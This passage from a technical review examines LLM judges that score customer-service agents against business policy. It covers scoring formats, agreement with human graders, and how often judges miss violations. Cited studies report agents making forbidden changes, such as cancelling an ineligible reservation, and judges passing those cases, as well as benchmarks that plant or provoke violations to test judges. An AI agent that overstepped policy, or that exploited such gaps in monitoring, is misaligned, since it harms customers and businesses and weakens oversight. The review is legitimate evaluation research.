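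That experiment shows that the two methods differ, but not which is more accurate. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on instruction-following, found that judging each criterion in its own call, with reasoning, was more reliable than judging a whole checklist in one pass. Peng and colleagues also found that accuracy on coding transcripts fell once a call held four or five checks. Separate calls may also reduce halo, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them by default. *LegalScope* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, similarly withholds earlier dimension scores from its evaluator. The drawback is again that the judge must reread the transcript for each call.

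#### Reason before score

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a written explanation can affect the score only if it comes before the score. Dialpad's format puts the explanation after the scores, where it can only justify them, although a model that reasons privately before answering may already have reasoned about the scores.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) measured the effect of reasoning before scoring on general tasks scored from 1 to 5, with every level described. Given the full criteria and a reference answer, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.666 when it reasoned first and 0.664 when it gave only a number. Without the criteria and the reference, the correlations were 0.487 and 0.422. Reasoning therefore helped mainly when the judge had more to work out. It may be more useful for a policy judge than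 it was in this test, because a policy judge has to find events in a long log. The shop also needs the reasons so that people can check disputed scores.

#### A reference answer

The same study removed the criteria and the reference answer in turn. The criteria included the quality to be judged and the descriptions of the levels.

| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o: correlation with human scores | Llama 3.1 70B: correlation with human scores |
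|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The criteria mattered more than the reference answer, and the weaker judge depended more on both. The shop could write a reference answer for a test case, such as "verify identity, then refund $170." But live cases don't come with one, and there is no single right answer when a clause is ambiguous.

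Yamauchi and colleagues also found that describing only levels 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. This is evidence against describing the middle levels, at least for general quality, where a judge can guess what lies between bad and good. But a judge couldn't tell from levels 1 and 5 alone how the shop ranks a late identity check against an unfinished one.

#### Scored examples

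Neither customer-service prompt includes scored examples, although Huynh and colleagues' results on essays and instruction-following support using them. The shop could show the judge its disputed transcript, in which the agent matched an email address and order number, along with the agreed score of 1 for required checks. The shop would then have to leave that transcript out of any test of the judge.

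Human-scored cases can also be used to correct the judge's scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) leaves the judge model unchanged and fits a correction that maps the judge's output to human scores, using one set of human-scored texts. It then checks on a separate set whether the corrected scores agree with the human ones.

#### Repeated calls and several judges

A judge can give the same transcript different scores because models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores still matched the true order of the answers equally well, with a rank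 correlation of about 0.88 at each temperature. A single score at a high temperature is therefore unreliable for judging one case, even when average scores rank the cases well.

Averaging several sampled scores can also match human scores more closely than using the judge's single most likely response. When Yamauchi and colleagues had GPT-4o always give its most likely response, its correlation with human scores was 0.635. The average of five random samples reached 0.666, while the median and the majority vote both reached about 0.65. If a judge's samples are split between 4 and 5, the average reflects that split, but a majority vote returns only one of the two scores.

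Calling the same judge repeatedly doesn't remove its systematic errors, but judges from different developers may make different errors, which is a reason to use several. Laskar and colleagues ran five judges separately, once each per transcript, and found only moderate agreement on passes and fails. Averaging several judges' scores can hide the most useful information, their disagreements. If two judges give required checks a 5 and a third gives a 1, the average is 3.7, but someone should find out why the third score was so low.

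### Reading a score from probabilities

Just before a judge writes its score, it has a probability for every token it could write next. Software normally keeps only the digit that the judge writes. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced a method that uses the probabilities of all five digits. If p(s) is the probability of score s, then

expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

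If the judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to scores of 3, 4 and 5, its most likely answer is 5, but its expected score is 0.3 + 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.5. If it were certain of a 5, its most likely answer would be the same and its expected score would be 5, so only the expected score reflects the difference in certainty.

The judge may give some of the probability to tokens that aren't scores. If these take 10% in the example, the three digits have 0.09, 0.27 and 0.54, and the sum falls from 4.5 to 4.05. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the formula that divides by the total probability of the five digits, which brings the result back to 4.5.

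Liu and colleagues wanted to solve two problems: judges often gave most texts the same score, such as 3, and they gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so many texts tied. The team tested the method on news summaries, which the judge scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The prompt defined each quality but did not describe the score levels. Using probabilities raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

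GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the team estimated them by sampling 20 scores per text. Sampling adds some error. In the example above, individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.67, so the standard error is about 0.15 for an average of 20 samples and 0.30 for an average of five. Five samples may therefore be too few to distinguish a 4.5 from a 4.2.

Later work supports the method more strongly for choosing between answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of chat answers with a known preferred answer. The expected judgement was more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons. It raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88% when GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without reasoning first.

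The gain was smaller when GPT-4o reasoned first, with a rise from 85.1% to 87.4%. Wang and colleagues explain that writing out its reasoning commits the judge to one line of thought, so the probability is concentrated on fewer scores. In the headphones case, once the judge has written that the refund came before the identity check, it will likely put nearly all the probability on a score of 3. The shop therefore can't expect much from this method if it also wants the judge to give its reason before the score.

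Expected scores can also be misleading when anchors describe specific events. Suppose the judge puts half its probability on 5 and half on 1 because it is unclear whether the identity tool ever returned "verified". The expected score is 3.0, but the shop's anchor for a 3 describes a late check, and the judge gave that score no probability. Such cases should go to a human grader, and the spread of the probabilities can help find them.

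### Unstable and crowded scores

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary written scores vary. They had 12 open-weight judges score answers to 5,000 prompts from a general chat dataset, one answer at a time. Each prompt had a preferred and a rejected answer. One version of the rubric had five levels and the other had ten, with every level described. Each judge scored each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

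Even the most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time. Some smaller judges did so 40% to 50% of the time.

The scores also clustered near the top. On the ten-point scale, the two steadiest judges gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8. The printed ten-point prompt mistakenly specifies an integer from 1 to 5, but the judges evidently used the higher numbers. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B gave both answers the same score in about 42% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 69%. Llama's ties fell to about 27% on the ten-point scale.

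Girrbach and colleagues tried three remedies:

- a probability-weighted score from 0 to 10
- the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether an answer is good
- a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge model's internal activity

All three always give the same result for the same input, which removes the instability, but their accuracy varied widely by judge. The table compares the probability-weighted score with an ordinary written score from 1 to 10, averaged over ten sets of paired answers and up to seven sets of answers with known 1-to-5 ratings. Ties between written scores were broken at random.

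| Judge | Correct choice in pairs: written | Correct choice in pairs: weighted | Correlation with known ratings: written | Correlation with known ratings: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% | 71% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 0.55 | 0.16 |

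Weighting helped the first three judges choose the better of two answers but hardly changed how well their scores correlated with known ratings. The correlation matters more to the shop, which needs a score for each case and rarely compares two replies to the same customer. Weighting made both results worse for the Qwen models. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the prompt and produced no usable weighted scores.

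The differences in the table can't be attributed to the probabilities alone, because the judging setup also differed. For the written scores, judges had a description of every level and wrote feedback before scoring. For the weighted scores, they had descriptions of only 0 and 10 and gave a number without feedback.

The other two remedies had a similar weakness. The "yes" probabilities mostly fell close to 0 or 1, so they separated pairs well but matched graded ratings less well. Probes helped with some judges whose probabilities were unreliable. With a probe, Qwen3 14B chose correctly in 78% of pairs, but its correlation with known ratings was 0.48, below the 0.53 for its written scores. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't have when they rent a closed model.

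None of this clearly solves the crowding, since weighted scores from Selene and Llama still varied little. Girrbach and colleagues point out that such scores can be stretched over a wider range without changing their order, but stretching adds no information about which answers are better. The stretched scores would also no longer match the shop's anchors. For example, the anchor for a 3 describes a late identity check, but stretching could turn that 3 into a 2.

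Changing the rubric is another way to reduce crowding. In *LegalScope*, the first rubric was a checklist that gave too many answers the top score. A stricter version fixed this but lowered scores too much for ordinary omissions, so a third version kept the high standard for the top score and dropped some of the caps. The shop can reduce crowding less this way because its rubric gives ordinary compliance a 5, so a good agent's scores should be crowded there. It can reduce only the crowding caused by breaches that score too high, by giving each breach a lower anchor that the judge can recognise in the log.

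## How closely judges match human graders

Borkakoty and colleagues compared the judge in DRIP-R, their benchmark of ambiguous retail returns, with people who scored some of the same conversations. The judge agreed with the graders' consensus more than the graders agreed with each other. However, the graders agreed so little that this is weaker evidence for the judge than it seems.

### DRIP-R's graders and its judge

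GPT-4o-mini wrote 500 return requests for the benchmark. An expert picked 60 varied ones, and a model decided each three times. The team kept the 35 whose outcome changed between runs and five whose outcome did not. In one of the 40, a customer has a problem with one T-shirt from a discounted three-pack, and the policy doesn't settle whether part of a bundle can be returned.

Three expert graders then scored 30 conversations from ten of these tasks. Each grader scored 15 conversations, including five shared with each colleague, so about half the conversations had two graders and the rest had one. The graders answered 11 questions on a 1-to-5 scale, including whether the outcome is "clearly justified by the return policy given the task facts". The paper lists the questions but doesn't describe the five levels, and the graders' full guidelines are in a supplement.

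The judge was GPT-5.4. Its prompt included five of the 30 conversations as scored examples, and the team tested it on the other 25. The table shows the judge's results alongside two chance levels and the graders' agreement with each other.

| Scores compared | Exact agreement | Adjacent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders | 23% | 72% |
| Judge and consensus | 45% | 84% |
| Two people picking at random from 1 to 5 | 20% | 52% |
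| Two people picking at random from 3 to 5 | 33% | 78% |

The graders gave identical scores about as often as they would have by picking at random. Borkakoty and colleagues interpret the 72% agreement within one point as a sign that graders agreed on the direction of a judgement and differed only on the precise number. But most of the weighted kappas were at or below zero, which counts against this interpretation because quadratic weights penalise one-point gaps only lightly. If the graders mainly used the top three scores, 72% would also be slightly worse than chance. However, each pair of graders shared only five conversations, so the kappas are very imprecise.

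The judge's 84% is hard to interpret for the same reason. A judge that gave every conversation a 4 would be within one point of every consensus score of 3, 4 or 5. The paper gives no kappa or correlation between judge and consensus, so the figures don't show how well the judge separates good conduct from bad.

#### What near-zero bias can hide

Policy support had the smallest signed biases, at +0.04 for the conversation and +0.08 for the final decision. But errors in opposite directions cancel in a signed bias. The published averages for the final decision imply that the judge matched the consensus in 11 of the 25 cases, was off by one point in 9, and was off by two or more in 5. Its overestimates totaled 11 points and its underestimates 9, so the bias was (11 − 9)/25, or 0.08, although the average absolute error was 0.8 points.

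With 25 cases, this result is compatible with a true bias from about −0.4 to +0.6. Adjacent agreement on the final decision was 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 91%. Some of the held-out conversations may also involve the same return requests as the five examples, since all 30 conversations came from ten tasks.

The paper reports a mean bias of +0.33 across the ten dimensions in its results. This figure appears to treat the −0.29 bias on reasoning quality as positive, since the ten signed values average +0.28. The judge was most lenient (+0.88) when scoring whether the stated resolution matched what the agent had promised and done.

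#### How the team made the consensus

The consensus labels were skewed toward higher scores. When two graders disagreed, they were meant to settle on a score with an adjudicator, but about 75% of disagreements had no explicit resolution, and for those the team used the higher score. When a conversation had only one grader, that person's score became the "consensus".

When two graders scored the same conversation, they differed by one point on 49% of scores and by at least two on 28%, so the average gap was at least 1.05 points. Taking the higher score instead of the midpoint adds half the gap, or about 0.53 points. If the higher score was chosen in 75% of disagreements and half the conversations had two graders, the labels rose by about 0.53 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.2 points. A judge whose scores matched these labels on average would then be about 0.2 points more lenient than the average grader.

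### Can a judge agree better than people do?

Suppose one grader gives a refund decision a 2 and another gives it a 4. A judge that gives it a 3 is within one point of both, while the graders are two points apart. If the graders compromise on 3, the judge matches their consensus. A judge that scores near the middle can therefore look more reliable than either grader without detecting anything they missed.

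He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked for this effect in three sets of human ratings, covering code summaries, commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and code readability. Commit messages were rated from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and the others from 1 to 5. None of the ratings concerned business policy. Earlier studies had compared the judge with the median of all the graders, but compared the graders only with one another. This gave the judge an easier target, because a median is steadier than one person's score.

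To make the comparison fairer, the team held out each grader in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. Under this comparison, the best judge from each original study did worse overall than a held-out person. On commit messages that the graders disagreed about, it also reduced GPT-4's apparent advantage in judging how well a message explained a change.

Looking only at disputed cases can also mislead, because those cases were selected for disagreement among the human graders. That selection guarantees that the graders look inconsistent, but not that a judge does if its scores played no part in it. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a held-out human, the human also seemed to beat the panel on disputed code summaries. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges.

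This method needs at least four graders per case to give a steady median, but DRIP-R had at most two, so its figures of 84% and 72% can't show that the judge is better than a human grader. The two figures also come from different sets of conversations.

### Judges and graders on other scales

OlaBench reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between judge and expert scores on a 1-to-5 policy scale, which suggests that LLM judges' scores can closely follow people's. Rank correlation doesn't measure how often the scores matched.

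In a test of a university's policy assistant, an LLM judge fell short of matching human graders even when the graders agreed with each other. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked the assistant 43 questions, mostly about exam deferrals, scheduling and privacy. Three human graders and GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness (whether the policy documents support the answer) and correctness. The judge's prompt included scored examples of a high, a middling and a low answer.

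The team scored two versions of the assistant, both built on the same small Llama model. The deployed version was compressed to save computing power, and the other ran at full precision. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the graders and linearly weighted kappa for the judge, so its columns are only roughly comparable.

| Version and dimension | Graders with each other (alpha) | Judge with graders (linear kappa) | Exact matches, judge and graders |
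|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed, groundedness | 0.894 | 0.400 | 28 of 39 |
| Deployed, correctness | 0.687 | 0.144 | 18 of 43 |
| Full precision, groundedness | 0.661 | 0.389 | 29 of 39 |
| Full precision, correctness | 0.643 | 0.463 | 30 of 43 |

For the deployed version, pairs of human graders had an average linear kappa of 0.87 on groundedness, compared with 0.400 for the judge. Ambiguous policy or careless grading is unlikely to explain the gap, because the human graders mostly agreed with each other.

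The kappa for correctness more than tripled when the answers changed, although the judge, graders and rubric stayed the same. So the judge's agreement with people depends partly on the answers it scores. Farinas and colleagues suggest that the judge agrees with people more when the answers are better, but two versions are too few to establish this. A shop that replaces its agent should test its judge again on the new one.

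The strongest results on agents' transcripts come from a scale wider than five points. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated consulting interviews. A language model playing the interviewer gave each agent a business problem, and the agent had to ask for missing facts and then recommend a solution. An LLM judge and three human graders scored 500 transcripts from 0 to 10 for structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication. The judge's overall scores correlated at 0.887 with the graders' average, and 85% were within one point of it.

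That 85% meets a stricter standard than DRIP-R's 84%, because one point is a tenth of the range from 0 to 10 but a quarter of the range from 1 to 5. The graders were also much more consistent. Their average had a reliability of 0.892, which implies about 0.73 for a single grader. The judge's rank correlation was lower, at 0.736, so it may have been better at separating very weak transcripts from good ones than at ordering transcripts of similar quality. Agreement also varied by dimension. For structure, 90% of scores were within one point, compared with only 67% for quantitative reasoning. The task was to solve a business problem, so the results don't show how well the judge would apply a company's rules.

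Graders are more likely to match by chance on a scale with fewer levels. Two people picking at random from 0, 1 and 2 would match 33% of the time and be within one point 78% of the time. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this three-level scale to score which values an agent's actions favour. Each item covers one checkpoint in the transcript and describes the conduct that earns a 2, a 1 and a 0. Even if a judge often matched people exactly on narrow, anchored items like these, it might not match them as well on a five-level score for a whole conversation.

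### Single cases and averages

A judge can score individual cases badly and still rank agents correctly. Suppose human graders give agent A a 4 on 80 of 100 cases and a 3 on the rest, averaging 3.8. They give agent B a 4 on 20 cases and a 3 on the rest, averaging 3.2. If the judge is off by one point on every case, too high or too low with equal chance, its errors will mostly cancel out in the averages, and it will almost certainly still rank A above B.

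Exact agreement is 0%, and the correlation between the judge's and graders' scores over all 200 cases is only about 0.45. If A deserves a 4 on one case and B a 3, the judge ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. But over 100 cases, the random errors largely cancel. The judge's average for each agent has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14. The true gap of 0.6 is more than four times that, so the judge will almost always rank A first.

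Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, measured agreement at both levels. The 25 models produced 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. A panel of three judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Both groups rated statements about the model's behaviour from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). These labels describe degrees of agreement rather than conduct, and the study involved no business policy.

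For single replies in the sample, the correlation between judges' and people's scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on which quality they rated. When scores were averaged by model, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. The table breaks these figures down, using the intraclass correlation (ICC) for single replies.

| Quality rated | Judges and people, single replies (ICC) | Judges and people, model averages (correlation) | Reliability of people's model averages |
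|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Averaging helped greatly with boldness and much less with verbosity. The last column shows that the human averages were unreliable, even with a median of 37 ratings per model. A shop that compares two similar agents on a few dozen cases may therefore get an unreliable ranking from human graders as well as from the judge. Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which tends to raise correlations.

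Averaging doesn't remove errors that favour one agent. If the judge in the example adds a point whenever an agent writes a long explanation, and only B does so, B's average rises to 4.2, overtaking A's. Scoring more cases would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Verbosity may have had a similar effect in Contreras's study, where the correlation between a model's average rating and its word count was 0.87 for the judges but 0.44 for people.

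For the university assistant, the human graders' average correctness score rose from 1.24 for the compressed version to 1.43 at full precision, but the judge's average rose much less. A university that relied on the judge would have underestimated how much quality it lost by running the compressed version.

DRIP-R's averages were stable. Across three runs, no model's average on a main dimension had a standard deviation above 0.11. Two other judges also ranked the agents in much the same order. But people scored too few conversations from each agent to show whether human rankings would match the judges'.

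### Why graders disagree

Borkakoty and colleagues attribute their graders' disagreement mainly to the lack of a single correct answer, though they concede that the small sample and the subjectivity of five-point ratings contributed. Their main explanation calls for a clearer policy. Critics could reasonably blame the graders instead, which would call for better grading, or the scale, which would call for new anchors.

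The policy is ambiguous, but that probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement. On the policy-support questions, graders rate whether the text justifies a decision, so two graders who both think a clause allows either a refund or a refusal should score both decisions highly. Some of the 11 questions, such as whether the agent's replies were too long, barely depend on the return policy. Yet the average weighted kappa across all 11 was only 0.04, which makes strong agreement on those questions unlikely.

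The judge also had to name the final outcome from seven options, such as a full refund or a refusal, and it matched the human label only 56% of the time. Overlapping categories might explain some of the disagreement. Ambiguous policy shouldn't matter much here, because the question is about what the agent did. In one sample record in the paper, the agent accepts one of three items and refuses the other two, and the outcome is labelled a full refund, though another person could reasonably call it a partial refund.

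The shop's headphones illustrate all three explanations. Suppose a customer broke the seal on the box but never took the headphones out, and the agent kept the 15% fee. One grader gives the decision a 5 and another gives it a 2.

- **Careless grading:** the second grader missed the customer's message about the broken seal.
- **A bad anchor:** both graders think the fee was right, but the agent first promised a full refund and the anchors don't say how much that should cost it.
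- **Several right answers:** the first grader thinks a broken seal makes the item "opened", and the second does not.

The shop can separate these by changing one thing at a time. It first asks each grader to rescore the same transcripts some weeks later, without seeing the earlier scores. It then gives one new group of graders new anchors with the old policy, and another group the old anchors with a clarified policy.

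| Cause of the disagreement | Same grader scores again | New anchors, old policy | Clarified policy, old anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless grading | Scores change | Disagreement remains | Disagreement remains |
| A bad anchor | Scores mostly stay the same | Agreement rises | Disagreement remains |
| Several right answers | Scores mostly stay the same | Disagreement remains | Agreement rises |

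The results will rarely be this clear. A vague anchor can make one grader waver between two scores, which looks like carelessness, and a batch of transcripts may have all three problems. The shop should also ask graders to cite the log entry and policy clause behind each score. The citations help separate mistakes, where a grader cites the wrong entry, from ambiguities, where two graders cite the same entry but read the clause differently.

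DRIP-R already has the material for the third test. Its team wrote a definite reading of each ambiguous clause and gave these readings to the agents, but only the judge scored the resulting conversations. If human graders also scored them and agreed much more than before, that would support the team's explanation. If they still agreed on only 23% of scores, the scale or the grading would be the more likely cause.

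When a policy has several right answers, forcing each grader to choose one score hides the other scores they would accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares these forced choices with response sets, in which people mark every rating they consider reasonable. On underspecified tasks, forced choices underestimated how often a property such as toxicity was present. When the data contain only forced choices, the paper recommends comparing the distributions of the judge's and graders' ratings instead of matching single labels.

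With response sets, the grader who gave the fee decision a 2 might also accept a 5, because she can see how a broken seal could count as opening the box. Both graders would then accept a judge's score of 5. If she rejected the 5, the shop would have to decide what "opened" means before it could call the judge right or wrong.

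## Missed violations and false alarms

Researchers have mostly used pass/fail labels to test whether judges detect policy breaches. Their results still matter for a five-point rubric, because a judge must detect a breach to mark it down. If an agent refunds $170 without calling the identity tool, the shop's rubric gives it a 1 for required checks, but a judge that overlooks the missing call will probably give it a 5. A false alarm can cause an equally large error. If the judge wrongly concludes that the agent never called the tool, a 5 becomes a 1, and the cap limits the whole case to 2.

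An average score can hide missed violations and false alarms because they can offset each other. Suppose 10 of 100 refunds deserve a 1 for required checks and the other 90 deserve a 5, so the true average is 4.6. A judge that gives a 5 to five of the violations and a 1 to five of the compliant refunds also produces an average of 4.6.

On a five-point scale, a judge can also give an intermediate score, such as a 3, when a breach seems possible but not certain. Error rates from pass/fail tests therefore don't translate directly to this scale. They mainly show how often a judge would give a high score to a case that deserves a low one, or the reverse.

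### Forbidden changes that judges passed

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, published in November 2026, analyzes 2,160 cases in which two agents (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) repeatedly worked through 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript twice without seeing the company's policy. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with the benchmark's pass/fail result in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 cases that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

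Benchmark answers can be wrong, so two graders also labelled 120 of the cases without seeing those answers or any judge's verdict. One was the study's author and the other a colleague at the same company. For each case, they assessed whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

In 11 of the 120 cases, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. In one, a customer asked to cancel a flight reservation that didn't qualify, and the agent cancelled it. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed it. The judge also passed the other 10, and did so again when its prompt included the policy.

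The software had shortened long transcripts before passing them to the judge, which might have hidden the evidence, so the author reran the judge on the full transcripts and also tried two stronger models.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct cases failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
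| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule comparing expected and actual changes | 0 | 24 | 2 |

The 53 wrong decisions include the 11 forbidden changes, changes with the wrong details or timing, and required changes that the agent never made.

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the older models at catching wrong decisions, although 11 forbidden changes are too few to measure its catch rate precisely. It caught 5 of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 72%. When given the policy, it missed none, but it was no better at telling good cases from bad ones. It marked nearly every case as failing, including 40 of the 55 that the graders considered fully correct.

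On policy compliance, no evaluator agreed with the graders more often than a rule that labels every case "compliant". With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 cases, that rule matched the graders 68.8% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the main judge and 46.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy.

This comparison is weak evidence against the judges, because the graders had trouble agreeing on compliance themselves. They first agreed on 65% of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. They then narrowed the criterion to ignore corrected mistakes and relabelled every case independently. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was 0.31 because both graders now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. They settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting. Labels this uncertain can't show much about which judge is best at scoring policy compliance. The forbidden changes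 are firmer evidence, because in 10 of the 11 cases both graders had independently decided that the agent's choice was wrong.

#### A rule that needs no judge

The rule in the last row of the table checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. It fails the agent if the two answers differ. The rule doesn't use a language model, so it always gives the same result for the same run.

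The rule was guaranteed its perfect score on forbidden changes, because a case counted among the 11 only if the agent had made a change the benchmark didn't expect, and the rule flags exactly those changes. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test. The rule caught 24 of them, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol caught without the policy. In 25 of the 29 cases it missed, the agent made an expected change but got the details or the timing wrong. In the headphones case, the rule would catch a refund on day 40 but not a refund of $200 instead of $170.

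The rule also needs part of the answer in advance. The study suggests that a company could specify for each type of request whether the agent should change anything. This would work for a question about opening hours, which should never lead to a refund, but not for a return, because the same request deserves a refund on day 22 and a refusal on day 40. For returns, a person or code that compares the dates has to apply the policy before the rule can run.

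### Finding the rule that applies

A judge has to identify which part of the policy governs an action before it can decide whether the agent broke that part. To test this with known answers, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, planted violations in simulated calls to airline, healthcare and insurance contact centres. They started from real companies' guidelines and used language models to write more. In each conversation, the agent followed a copy of the guidelines in which the researchers had replaced 30% of the workflow steps with incompatible ones, while the judge received the original. The software recorded which step the agent was following at each turn, so the researchers knew where each violation was and which guideline it broke.

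The benchmark has 318 conversations, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. For each agent turn, the judge had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had violated it. A compliant turn counts as right only if the judge found no violation and named the correct guideline. The table gives the range of results across the three industries.

| Judge | Violations flagged | Compliant turns right | Whole conversations right |
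|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 44–49% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column looks alarming because its standard is very strict. A conversation counts as right only if the judge names the correct guideline and gives the correct verdict at every turn. If a judge gets 92% of turns right and its errors are independent, it will get all 17 turns of a typical conversation right only 24% of the time. A company doesn't need this much accuracy just to know whether a conversation contains a breach, but it needs most of it to tell a developer which step went wrong.

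Yang and colleagues manually reviewed GPT-5's errors. In 180 of the 256 violations it missed (70%), the judge had matched the turn to the wrong guideline. Typically, the agent's mistake resembled a different step in the workflow, where it would have been acceptable. In another 41, the judge accepted something that only resembled the required action, and in 33 it overlooked evidence such as a missing request for a document.

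Choosing the wrong guideline was also the most common error on compliant turns, but it didn't always produce a false alarm. For example, one agent said a polite goodbye after transferring a customer to a colleague. GPT-5 correctly found no violation but cited the rule about transfers instead of the rule about closing a call. On a five-level rubric, this mistake does more harm when there is a violation, because the judge may lower the score on the wrong dimension.

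Actual false alarms often occurred because the judge added a requirement or failed to see that one had already been met. One customer asked an insurer to email her some documents, and the agent asked for her email address. GPT-5 marked this as a violation because the agent hadn't asked whether she preferred email or text message.

#### Violations chosen because a judge missed them

The researchers filtered for difficult violations. They generated a reply under each altered guideline and checked it with two models. One had to confirm that the agent's behaviour had changed. The other checked the reply against the original guideline, and the researchers kept the altered guideline only if this model found no violation. The benchmark therefore contains violations that at least one language model had already missed, and judges probably miss fewer violations in ordinary conversations.

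The filter also makes some labels doubtful. A reply that passed it is a real violation only if the second model was wrong to accept it. A human expert rechecked 100 of that model's verdicts and disagreed with 16, so at most 16 of those replies were violations that the model had missed. If more than 16 of the 100 had passed the filter, some of the benchmark's planted violations weren't violations. However, the researchers did instruct the model that wrote the altered guidelines to make them incompatible with the originals.

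In one published example, an airline's guideline requires the agent to transfer claims about damaged wheelchairs "to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent began taking the details of a claim itself, and GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow. The benchmark counts this as a missed violation, but a reasonable grader could agree with GPT-5.

The specially trained Qwen3-8B flagged violations better than GPT-5 in all three industries, although it is a small model trained on 1,400 examples, all about airlines. This suggests that a company could train a cheap judge for its own policy. But the training and test conversations came from the same software, so the model may partly have learned how that software writes violations.

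### A judge that flagged too much

The judge in *PROBE*, which trains a model to provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking policy, instead raised many false alarms. It checked four rules: ask for confirmation before changing anything, keep internal fare codes private, mention premium options when they are available, and suggest a return flight when the customer is likely to need one. Two of the researchers labelled 208 of these decisions themselves and disagreed with each other on only one. Of the other 207, the judge had flagged 77% as violations, while the researchers found violations in 20%.

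*CXBench* used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and a software engineering expert checked its verdicts on 120 transcripts of regulated customer service. The error rates can still be compared with those in *PROBE*, although a *CXBench* verdict covers all the process requirements for a case at once and a *PROBE* verdict covers a single rule.

| | *PROBE* | *CXBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, according to the graders | 42 of 207 (20%) | 93 of 120 (78%) |
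| Violations that the judge flagged | 38 of 42 (90%) | 83 of 93 (89%) |
| Compliant cases that the judge flagged | 121 of 165 (73%) | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Flags that the graders upheld | 38 of 159 (24%) | 83 of 87 (95%) |
| Passed cases that were violations | 4 of 48 (8%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |

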